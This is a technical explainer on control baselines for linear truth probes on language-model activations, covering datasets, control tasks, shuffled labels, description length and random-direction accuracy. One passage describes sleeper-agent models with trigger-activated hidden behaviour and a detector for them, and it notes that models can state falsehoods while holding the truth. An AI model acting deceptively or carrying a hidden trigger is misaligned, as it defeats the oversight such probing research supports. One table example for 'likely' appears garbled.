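# Control baselines for truth probes: testing whether a probe reads truth or surface features

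## Truth probes and the other explanations for their accuracy

A truth probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The language model's weights stay fixed during this training. Researchers want such probes because language models sometimes output falsehoods even when there is good evidence that they hold the correct information, and a working probe would give a reading that doesn't depend on the output. An accuracy of 95% is hard to interpret without a control baseline, which is the score a similar classifier achieves when it has no access to truth or when the language model contributes nothing.

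The method came from image recognition. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image networks, and Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to truthfulness in 2023, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Truth probes have often scored high since then. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that sorts unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy, using one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. But Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on statements containing the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took this as a sign that the probes may be picking up "other features that correlate with truth". They built a set of simple true/false datasets to investigate, and much of the later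 debate about controls uses those datasets.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, and it usually has several thousand entries.

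Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as a running sum. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the activations after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embeddings, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention component and $m_k$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP transforms each position separately. The term $h_0$ never drops out of the sum, so information about the bare words can persist into deep layers.

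Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a token position. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token of a statement can have gathered information from all of it. Marks and Tegmark also based their choice on an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the statement was true. Then they copied in single activations from a run in which the city was Toronto, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far each swap pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it.

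The probes took their input from the full stop ending each statement, at layer 15 in this model. At the word before it, the most prominent variation between statements sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the layer with the highest ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group. Middle layers tend to work best, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaked there in every model and dataset it covered.

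### Training a linear probe and scoring it

Running a set of labelled statements through the model gives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the activation vector for statement $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A linear probe is fitted to these pairs to find a truth direction $\theta$, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. The probe's score for a new statement depends on how far its activation lies along $\theta$.

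Logistic regression, the standard method, turns the position along $\theta$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training picks the $\theta$ and the offset $b$ that make the known labels as probable as possible, which means maximising

$$\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\right]$$

Marks and Tegmark centre their activations around zero and drop the offset.

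The mass-mean probe needs no such search. It averages the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and its direction runs from the false average to the true one:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p_{\mathrm{mm}}(x) = \sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^{\top}x)$$

When the training and test statements come from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each class's mean. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, this version has the same direction that logistic regression would find with unlimited data.

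The two methods give different directions when the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, which helps it classify but means the direction no longer points along truth. The difference of averages doesn't tilt, provided the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. If the true statements in the training set also run high on some other feature, the difference of averages includes that feature, and logistic regression can use it too. A feature other than truth that predicts the truth label in a given dataset is called a shortcut, and neither method guards against one.

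Scoring uses statements held out from training. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset to test whether the probe transfers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of statements that the probe labels correctly. The other common score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so a probe that scores every statement above the cut-off can have an AUROC of 1.0 and an accuracy of 50%.

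### The Marks and Tegmark datasets

Most of these datasets are templated: each fills a fixed sentence pattern with different words. Seven of them matter for the controls.

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | false |
| neg_cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. | true |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. | false |
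| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | true |
| larger_than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| smaller_than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | true |
| likely | … This study covers the latent demand outlook for | likely |

The two comparison datasets use the number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. These 45 words form 1,980 ordered pairs, which matches the number of statements in each dataset. The range was kept narrow for the sake of the plots. An earlier LLaMA model represents the gap between one and ten as much larger than the gap between fifty and sixty, so the size of the numbers dominated the plots when small numbers were included.

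Unlike the other datasets, *likely* has no truth labels. It consists of 10,000 machine-generated passages whose last token is either the most probable or the hundredth most probable continuation. The dataset is meant to show what a probe for plausibility alone looks like.

Marks and Tegmark used templates because they were testing whether a model has one representation of truth across different kinds of statement, not how well it copes with hard facts. They wanted claims that the models were very likely to get right and that varied little within a dataset apart from their truth. Less controlled datasets can contain debatable claims. One that they borrowed for extra testing labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true.

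The drawback is that only one or two slots in the sentence ever change, so the label depends entirely on what fills them. Any regularity in how the dataset's makers filled the slots is a possible shortcut, and it appears in the held-out statements as well as the training ones. Marks and Tegmark anticipated some of this. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. The comparison templates weren't balanced in this way, and Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that a classifier given only the words labels those statements almost perfectly.

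### Five other ways to get a high score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what else could have produced the score. A truth probe's accuracy has five main alternative explanations, and a different control tests each.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised items | Retrain the same probe on random labels |
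| Almost any direction would do | Score random directions that nobody trained |
| The wording gives the label away | Train a classifier on the words alone |
| The information is already in the word embeddings | Probe shallow layers and untrained networks |
| The probe reads another meaningful feature that goes with truth | Probe for the rival feature, or test where it and truth come apart |

**Memorised items.** The negated Spanish dataset has 354 statements, and an activation vector has several thousand entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling, even a meaningless one, so perfect accuracy on the training statements is no evidence that the probe reads truth. Testing on held-out statements helps, but in a templated dataset they reuse the same words, so whatever a probe has memorised about a word still helps it classify new statements. More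 flexible probes carry a larger risk of memorisation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that nonlinear classifiers may predict grammatical properties by memorising their training set, and that researchers may then credit the language model with an ability it hasn't shown.

Two groups of activations can lie so far apart that most directions in the space will separate them. Barez and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector in that work was built from pairs of prompts that needn't be related to the hidden behaviour, such as a question about doing something dangerous answered once with yes and once with no. It detected triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two clusters being far enough apart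 to stay separable along many directions. Such a detector can still serve as an alarm, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the chosen direction represents anything in particular.

**Wording and embeddings.** Wording and embeddings are closely related explanations for a probe's accuracy. A text-only classifier tests whether the label can be predicted from which words occur, without using a language model. A probe on the embedding layer measures what can be predicted before any later layer processes the input, including from information that training stored in each word's embedding. Even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input. Belinkov cites several studies in which classifiers decoded significant information from random features.

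A **rival feature** is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the probe is reading something meaningful from the model. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using a setup where they could control which features the representation contained. They left out the probed concept's feature and kept only a feature for the model's main task. When the concept and main-task labels were uncorrelated, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. Its accuracy rose as they increased the correlation, even though the concept's feature was still absent.

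A truth probe might be accurate because it detects what Marks and Tegmark call "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, rather than truth. This association correlates positively with truth in the cities dataset and negatively in neg_cities. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Decodable, decoded and used

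Discussions of truth probes often run three different claims together.

The claim that *truth is decodable from the activations* is about the language model. It means that some classifier of a stated kind could recover truth from the model's activations. The kind has to be stated because a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, a point that *Excess Separability* (2026) takes from earlier theoretical work. The claim is not trivial for linear probes, but a failed probe is weak evidence against it, since the failure shows at most that truth isn't linearly decodable at the layer and position tested.

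The claim that *this probe decodes truth* is about one trained direction, and it can be false even if the model represents truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case in which a truth probe fails even though truth remains linearly recoverable from the same model. Training a probe only on cases where the model follows its instructions cannot separate truth from the answer those instructions prescribe, so the probe may learn to detect the prescribed answer instead. The controls in the table mainly test this claim about the probe, so a probe that fails one of them may be a bad probe for a model that does represent truth.

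No accuracy score, with or without controls, can establish that the model uses what the probe decodes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating probe results as hypotheses about what matters causally, to be confirmed by intervening on the model. Marks and Tegmark did this by adding the probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives for true statements, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on the *cities* and *neg_cities* datasets together, the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and the mass-mean direction 0.85, although the two probes classify the test statements about equally well. The mass-mean direction from the *likely* dataset is a poor classifier of truth overall but still scored 0.70, so causal influence doesn't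 show that a probe reads truth either.

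## Control tasks, selectivity and random labels

Retraining a probe on meaningless labels shows how well it could perform by memorisation alone. The best-known version of this control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which examines whether a probe that predicts parts of speech has found grammatical structure in a model's activations or has just learned the tagging task.

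### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model with two layers of recurrent networks above its word embeddings. In their main task, the probe receives the activation for one word in a sentence and picks one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the set of tags, but replaces the correct answers:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, independently of every other word. Common tags come up more often, so the label frequencies resemble the real ones.
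2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the new labels and test it on held-out sentences.

If "cat" happens to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag everywhere. Grammar is no help here. The probe can do well on held-out sentences only by recognising which word an activation belongs to and recalling that word's tag. Its best possible accuracy is the share of held-out words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing earns on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

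$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. Here each distinct word draws one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They compared linear probes (or bilinear ones, the equivalent for pairs of words) with multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. With default settings, on ELMo's first layer, the accuracies in per cent were:

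| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by more than 21 points. The two probes would look equivalent on real accuracy alone. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% on the control labels, which it can only have memorised.

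The usual remedy for an over-flexible probe at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It didn't reliably help. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered selectivity for the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, raising selectivity to 16.6 while lowering accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points. Fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights could also help. A linear truth probe has no hidden layer to shrink, but a weight penalty can still limit it.

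Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that it uses each word's identity to guess the tag. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better. They used the same argument to distinguish the second layer from an untrained network with almost the same accuracy but much lower selectivity.

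### Shuffled labels in a truth dataset

A control task assigns each word a random label that all its occurrences share, so a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to the same words in new sentences. A shuffled-label control instead permutes the labels across individual examples, so memorising them doesn't help on new ones. Hewitt and Liang draw this contrast with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who trained neural networks on completely random labels and found the networks expressive enough to fit them.

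The difference is large for truth probes, which can often fit any labelling of their training statements. Take the 354 negated Spanish statements and LLaMA-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries. Suppose the 354 activation vectors are linearly independent, as vectors in such a large space generally are. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$ and write any labelling at all as a list $t$ of +1s and −1s. The equation

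$$X\theta = t$$

then has a solution, because there are more unknowns than equations. That solution is a direction that labels every statement "correctly", whatever the labels are.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem from 1965 gives the general rule. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, meaning that no accidental alignments occur among them, the number of labellings that a linear classifier with an offset can fit is

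$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

There are $2^N$ possible labellings. When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every term and equals $2^{N-1}$, so $C(N,d) = 2^N$ and the classifier can fit all of them. This condition holds for the translation statements and for the 1,980 statements in each comparison dataset. Even for the 10,000 passages in *likely*, the classifier can fit about 99% of all labellings. A weight penalty or an early end to training may stop a probe from reaching a perfect fit even when one exists.

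Memorising training labels doesn't help a probe on held-out statements. A probe trained on shuffled labels for the 283 training statements can fit them perfectly and will still average about 50% on the other 71, assuming that half of those are true. A probe trained on the real labels might score 95%. That score alone would show that the real labels follow some regularity that carries over to new statements. Subtracting the shuffled-label accuracy adds very little, because it is always near 50%, and the difference doesn't show what the regularity is.

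A shuffled-label control is more useful as a check on the experiment. For this check, the labels have to be shuffled before any other step, so that the held-out statements get random labels too. If average accuracy is then above chance, information about the held-out labels has leaked into training or into the choice of probe. A common cause is picking the best layer by its held-out score. With 71 statements, chance alone typically moves a score by about six percentage points. If LLaMA-2-13B's 40 layers gave independent results, the best of them would average about 63% on random labels. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller. Running the whole procedure on shuffled labels would measure it.

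Repeating the shuffle many times also gives the range of scores to expect when there is nothing to learn. That range can be wider than the six-point figure suggests. Statements whose activations lie close together tend to get the same prediction, so a probe with a meaningless direction may get a whole cluster right or wrong. A single shuffled run at 62% therefore isn't evidence of a leak, but an average of 62% over a hundred runs is.

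### Random labels for cities and numbers

A control task for a truth dataset can be closer to Hewitt and Liang's if random labels are assigned to the items that fill the template, such as cities or number words. Every statement about an item takes that item's label, and the probe is tested on new statements about the same items. The usefulness of this control depends on how the dataset reuses its items.

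In *cities*, if Baghdad gets the random label "true", both its true statement and its false one get that label. The probe trains on one statement and is tested on the other. A good score would show that the city's identity is easy to read at the full stop and that the probe can memorize a label for it.

But storing a label for each city wouldn't help on the real task. A probe that had learned "Baghdad means true" from the correct statement about Baghdad would misclassify the incorrect one. Memorising cities pushes held-out accuracy below 50% whenever a city's two statements fall on different sides of the split, so high accuracy on *cities* can't come from this kind of memorisation, even if control accuracy is also high.

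The comparison statements are more vulnerable to memorisation. Each of the 45 number words comes first in 44 statements, so a random 80% split leaves about 35 training statements per word. The control would label each statement by its first number word. Since nearly every word would appear in both the training and test sets, a probe that memorised each word's label could approach 100% accuracy. Memorising first words also helps on the real task, because in this dataset "Ninety-nine is larger than …" is always true and "Fifty-one is larger than …" is always false. Guessing the more common label for each first word gets 1,496 of the 1,980 statements right, or about 76%.

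If the control probe scored 55% on these random labels while the real probe scored 95%, that would be good evidence against word-by-word memorisation, because it would show that a probe of this design can't do much of it. A control score of 95% would be harder to interpret. It would show that the probe can memorise number words at that layer, but not whether it did so when the real labels offered something easier to learn.

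### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but think control tasks measure the wrong thing. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Selecting probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at lookup, and Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorisation should count against a probe when learning words is a normal part of knowing a language.

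They also reject the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it". They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. The prediction loss of any probe $q$, written $H_q(T \mid R)$, gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

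A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

This advice suits truth probes poorly because of a result that Pimentel and colleagues prove themselves. If no two contexts produce exactly the same vector, the sentence can be recovered from its activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does. A sufficiently powerful truth probe could therefore recover "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" from the activations and look up the answer in its own weights, and we would learn nothing about the language model from its success. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they leave it to others to define "easily".

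The objection about memorisation is also weaker when the label is truth. A word's identity is fair evidence for its part of speech, but a truth probe is supposed to get the facts from the model. The control should therefore detect a probe that has memorised facts about cities itself.

Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control tasks with a different baseline, in which they subtract the information available from a deliberately impoverished version of the representation. They compared BERT, a language model whose representations depend on context, with fastText word vectors, which do not. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT provided more information in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. For dependency labels, the largest gain was about 12%, in English. For truth, the natural baseline is the words of the statement alone, an idea that conditional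 probing develops.

Another problem is the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 with three methods: logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, and a learned prompt that makes the language model output the label. They then reset GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the experiment. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should have stayed about the same.

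| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 74.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.6 | 45.7 | 24.4 |
| Logistic regression | 48.8 | 35.8 | 40.8 |

It fell for all three methods. On the random network, the learned prompt did little better than guessing the most common label, on both the real and control tasks. By that test it learns the least on its own, even though it looks like the least selective method.

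Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations, because it measures how easily a particular probe can identify words at a particular layer of a model. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo layers relied on this dependence. Their linear probe's control accuracy drops from 71.2% at the first layer to 65.2% at the second. For truth probes, selectivity can therefore rise from one layer to the next just because individual words become harder to identify, even if the model represents truth equally well at both layers.

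### Measuring the cost of the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the random labels but replace accuracy with description length. This is the number of bits that a sender who has the activations and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the activations, including the bits that describe the probe used to compress them. The message is short when a simple rule fits the labels well, and long when the probe relies on a huge table of exceptions, even if its final accuracy is high.

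One of their two methods never sends the probe at all. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

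where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns the pattern early saves bits on all the later blocks.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the probe with two hidden layers. Their accuracies differ slightly from Hewitt and Liang's because they scored the test set rather than the development set.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real labels (kilobits) | Control labels (kilobits) |
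|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity is negative. Description length is still greater for the random tags, as expected, at about 1.7 times that for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but description length was never shorter for them.

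The last two columns also bear on the reversal between ELMo's layers. The real tags take fewer bits to send from the first layer than from the second, so by this measure the first layer is the better source of part-of-speech information. The second layer has higher selectivity, and the control labels take many more bits to send from it. This fits with words being harder to identify in the second layer, and gives no reason to think that grammar is easier to read there.

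Sending the true/false labels for the 354 translation statements takes 354 bits without compression. Shuffled labels can't take fewer on average, because each trained probe predicts the next block at chance, however perfectly it fits the previous ones. Description length therefore penalizes the meaningless fits that the counting argument allows, but not shortcuts. If "true" always went with some simple feature of the wording, a probe could learn the rule from a few statements, and the message would be short.

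### Two applications from 2026

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a control task to check whether a model's activations contain the answer to simple tasks, such as naming an object's usual colour. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and it counted as right if the correct word was among its ten highest-scoring words. For each probe, Nadaf trained a matching control probe with every input assigned a random answer from the same task. To count as a success, a probe had to score at least 0.10 and beat its control by at least 0.05.

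The rule rejected six apparent successes, all on the colour task, one in each of the six models. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common colours for every object will usually have the right one in its top ten. By contrast, on the task of naming a word's broader category, the real probe for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model scored 0.94 and the control scored 0.17.

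Nadaf's control has the same name as Hewitt and Liang's but tests something different. The held-out inputs are objects that the probe never saw in training, so memorised object–colour pairs don't help, and the control score can only reflect how common each answer is overall. Memorisation showed up instead as a drop in score between training and test. Of 591 probes that scored at least 0.95 on their training data, 426 scored below 0.10 on new inputs.

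The rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem that the colours are absent from the activations. In three of the six models, the colour control scored above 0.95, so even a perfect probe couldn't have beaten it by the required 0.05. For those models, a rejection only shows that the measure was too easy.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed their controls around a particular shortcut. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation 1 if the model then answered correctly. Across 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted this label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

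Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do fairly well by working out an activation's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this:

| Control | Llama control AUROC | Llama selectivity | Qwen control AUROC | Qwen selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
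| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Assigning a random label to each position is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of words. It shows how well the probe can identify a position. Shuffling labels within positions is more informative because each position keeps its real success rate but the labels are otherwise random, so the control probe can use only the shortcut. Its AUROC of 0.552 therefore estimates how well a probe can do from position alone. The real probe's AUROC is 0.284 higher, and that margin needs another explanation. The margin was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the real probe was barely above chance.

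### Why shortcuts pass the control

Random labels usually break every link between a statement and its label, including the links that create shortcuts. For example, a probe trained on *larger_than* might learn to read whether the first number exceeds the second. A model would naturally represent this comparison, and it matches the truth label on every statement in the dataset, so the probe would score close to 100%. If the probe were retrained on shuffled labels, its accuracy would fall to about 50%, because the comparison would no longer predict the label.

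A probe that read truth itself would get the same two scores. The control probe is a separate classifier, trained from scratch on different labels, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what the original probe learned. Two explanations that predict the same real accuracy must therefore predict the same selectivity. Assigning each number word a random label changes the control score, but the argument still holds. Garg's text-only classifier scores 0.99 on *larger_than*, so the shortcut in that dataset could account for nearly all of a probe's success.

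Mehrafarin and Konstas's second control avoids the problem when the researcher can name the shortcut in advance. For *larger_than*, one could shuffle the labels only among statements with the same first number word. A control probe could then still reach about 76% by memorising first words, so a real probe at 99% would have to be using something more, which could be the second number word. Shuffling only among statements that share both words can't rule this out, because each ordered pair occurs just once in the dataset. Every group would contain a single statement, so no label would move and selectivity would be zero even for a probe that reads truth.

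## Random directions and untrained probes

A random-direction baseline involves no learning, unlike random labels, which test what a probe can learn by memorising. The researcher draws a random direction in activation space, keeps the real labels, and measures how well the direction separates true statements from false ones. Even with equal numbers of each, accuracy can be much higher than 50%, because researchers sometimes choose a direction's sign after seeing the labels, and because true and false statements can lie so far apart that many directions separate them.

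### Contrast-consistent search and the choice of sign

The debate about this baseline began with an unsupervised probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without any labels. It works on yes-no questions:

1. Answer each question $q_i$ both ways, giving one text that ends in "Yes" ($x_i^+$) and one that ends in "No" ($x_i^-$). Exactly one of them is true.
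2. Take the model's activation at the last token of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the final word itself is less of a distraction.
3. Fit a linear probe $p$ that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

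4. Answer "Yes" if the average of $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ is above 0.5.

The squared difference pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The minimum stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. On UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, CCS averaged 82.1% over ten datasets, compared with 89.8% for logistic regression with labels. On GPT-J, an early model trained only to predict text, CCS averaged 61.7% and logistic regression 78.1%.

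The loss is the same for a probe that answers every question correctly and one that answers every question wrongly. Burns and colleagues therefore computed test accuracy under both labellings of the predictions and kept the higher one. They also describe a way to choose the labelling without using labels. If two statements fall into different clusters, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true is false, and the cluster it falls into is the one containing false statements.

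Keeping the better labelling raises the chance level. Suppose a probe guesses at random on $n$ balanced test questions and has accuracy $A$. Flipping the sign turns any shortfall below 50% into an equal excess above it, so the expected score is

$$E[\max(A, 1-A)] = \tfrac12 + E\,|A - \tfrac12| \approx \tfrac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

If a random direction's predictions are independent coin flips, choosing the better sign gives an expected accuracy of 54% on 100 questions and 52% on 400. Burns and colleagues tested on 400 questions for most datasets. But a random direction may put a whole group of similar questions on the same side, and choosing the sign then raises accuracy much more.

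### The expected accuracy of a random direction

Let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each class, assumed equal for both. Let $\theta$ be a random direction whose entries are independent standard normal variables. The projections of the two class means onto $\theta$ each lie $|\theta^\top\delta|/2$ from their midpoint, which equals $\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert\,|Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

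The variance of the projected activations within a class is $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$. Its average over all draws is the trace of $\Sigma$, which is the total within-class variance. If that variance is spread over many directions, $\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$ stays close to this average for nearly every draw. The midpoint then lies about $a|Z|$ standard deviations from each class mean, where

$$a = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert/2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}}$$

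With the cut-off at the midpoint and the better sign chosen, the accuracy is $\Phi(a|Z|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Averaging over directions takes one more step. Let $W$ be a second, independent standard normal variable, so that $\Phi(a|Z|)$ is the probability that $W$ is less than $a|Z|$. $W$ is negative half the time, which contributes 1/2. The rest is the probability that $W$ lies between 0 and $a|Z|$. The point $(Z, W)$ is equally likely to lie at any angle from the origin, and the condition holds in two wedges of angle $\arctan(a)$ each, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. Therefore

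$$E[\text{accuracy}] = \frac12 + \frac{\arctan(a)}{\pi}$$

The same argument for AUROC replaces $a$ with $\sqrt2\,a$.

| $a$ | Mean accuracy | Random directions above 95% accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57.8% | almost none | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 41% | 0.89 |

When $a = 1$, the accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so a tenth of random directions do at least as well as a trained probe at 95%. Without the sign choice, the mean accuracy would be exactly 50% for every value of $a$, because the accuracies of $\theta$ and $-\theta$ add up to 100%.

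The formula also applies to CCS, where the offset drops out, so the probe outputs "Yes" exactly when $\theta^\top$ times the difference between the two normalised activations is positive. The two classes are the questions whose answer is "Yes" and those whose answer is "No".

A random direction can score near chance even when truth is easy to decode. For example, suppose activations have 1,024 entries, the within-class variance is spread equally over all of them, and each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint. The direction between the means then classifies 97.7% of statements correctly. Along a random direction, the distance from each mean to the midpoint typically shrinks by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,024, to 2/32 of a standard deviation. Random directions therefore average only 52% accuracy.

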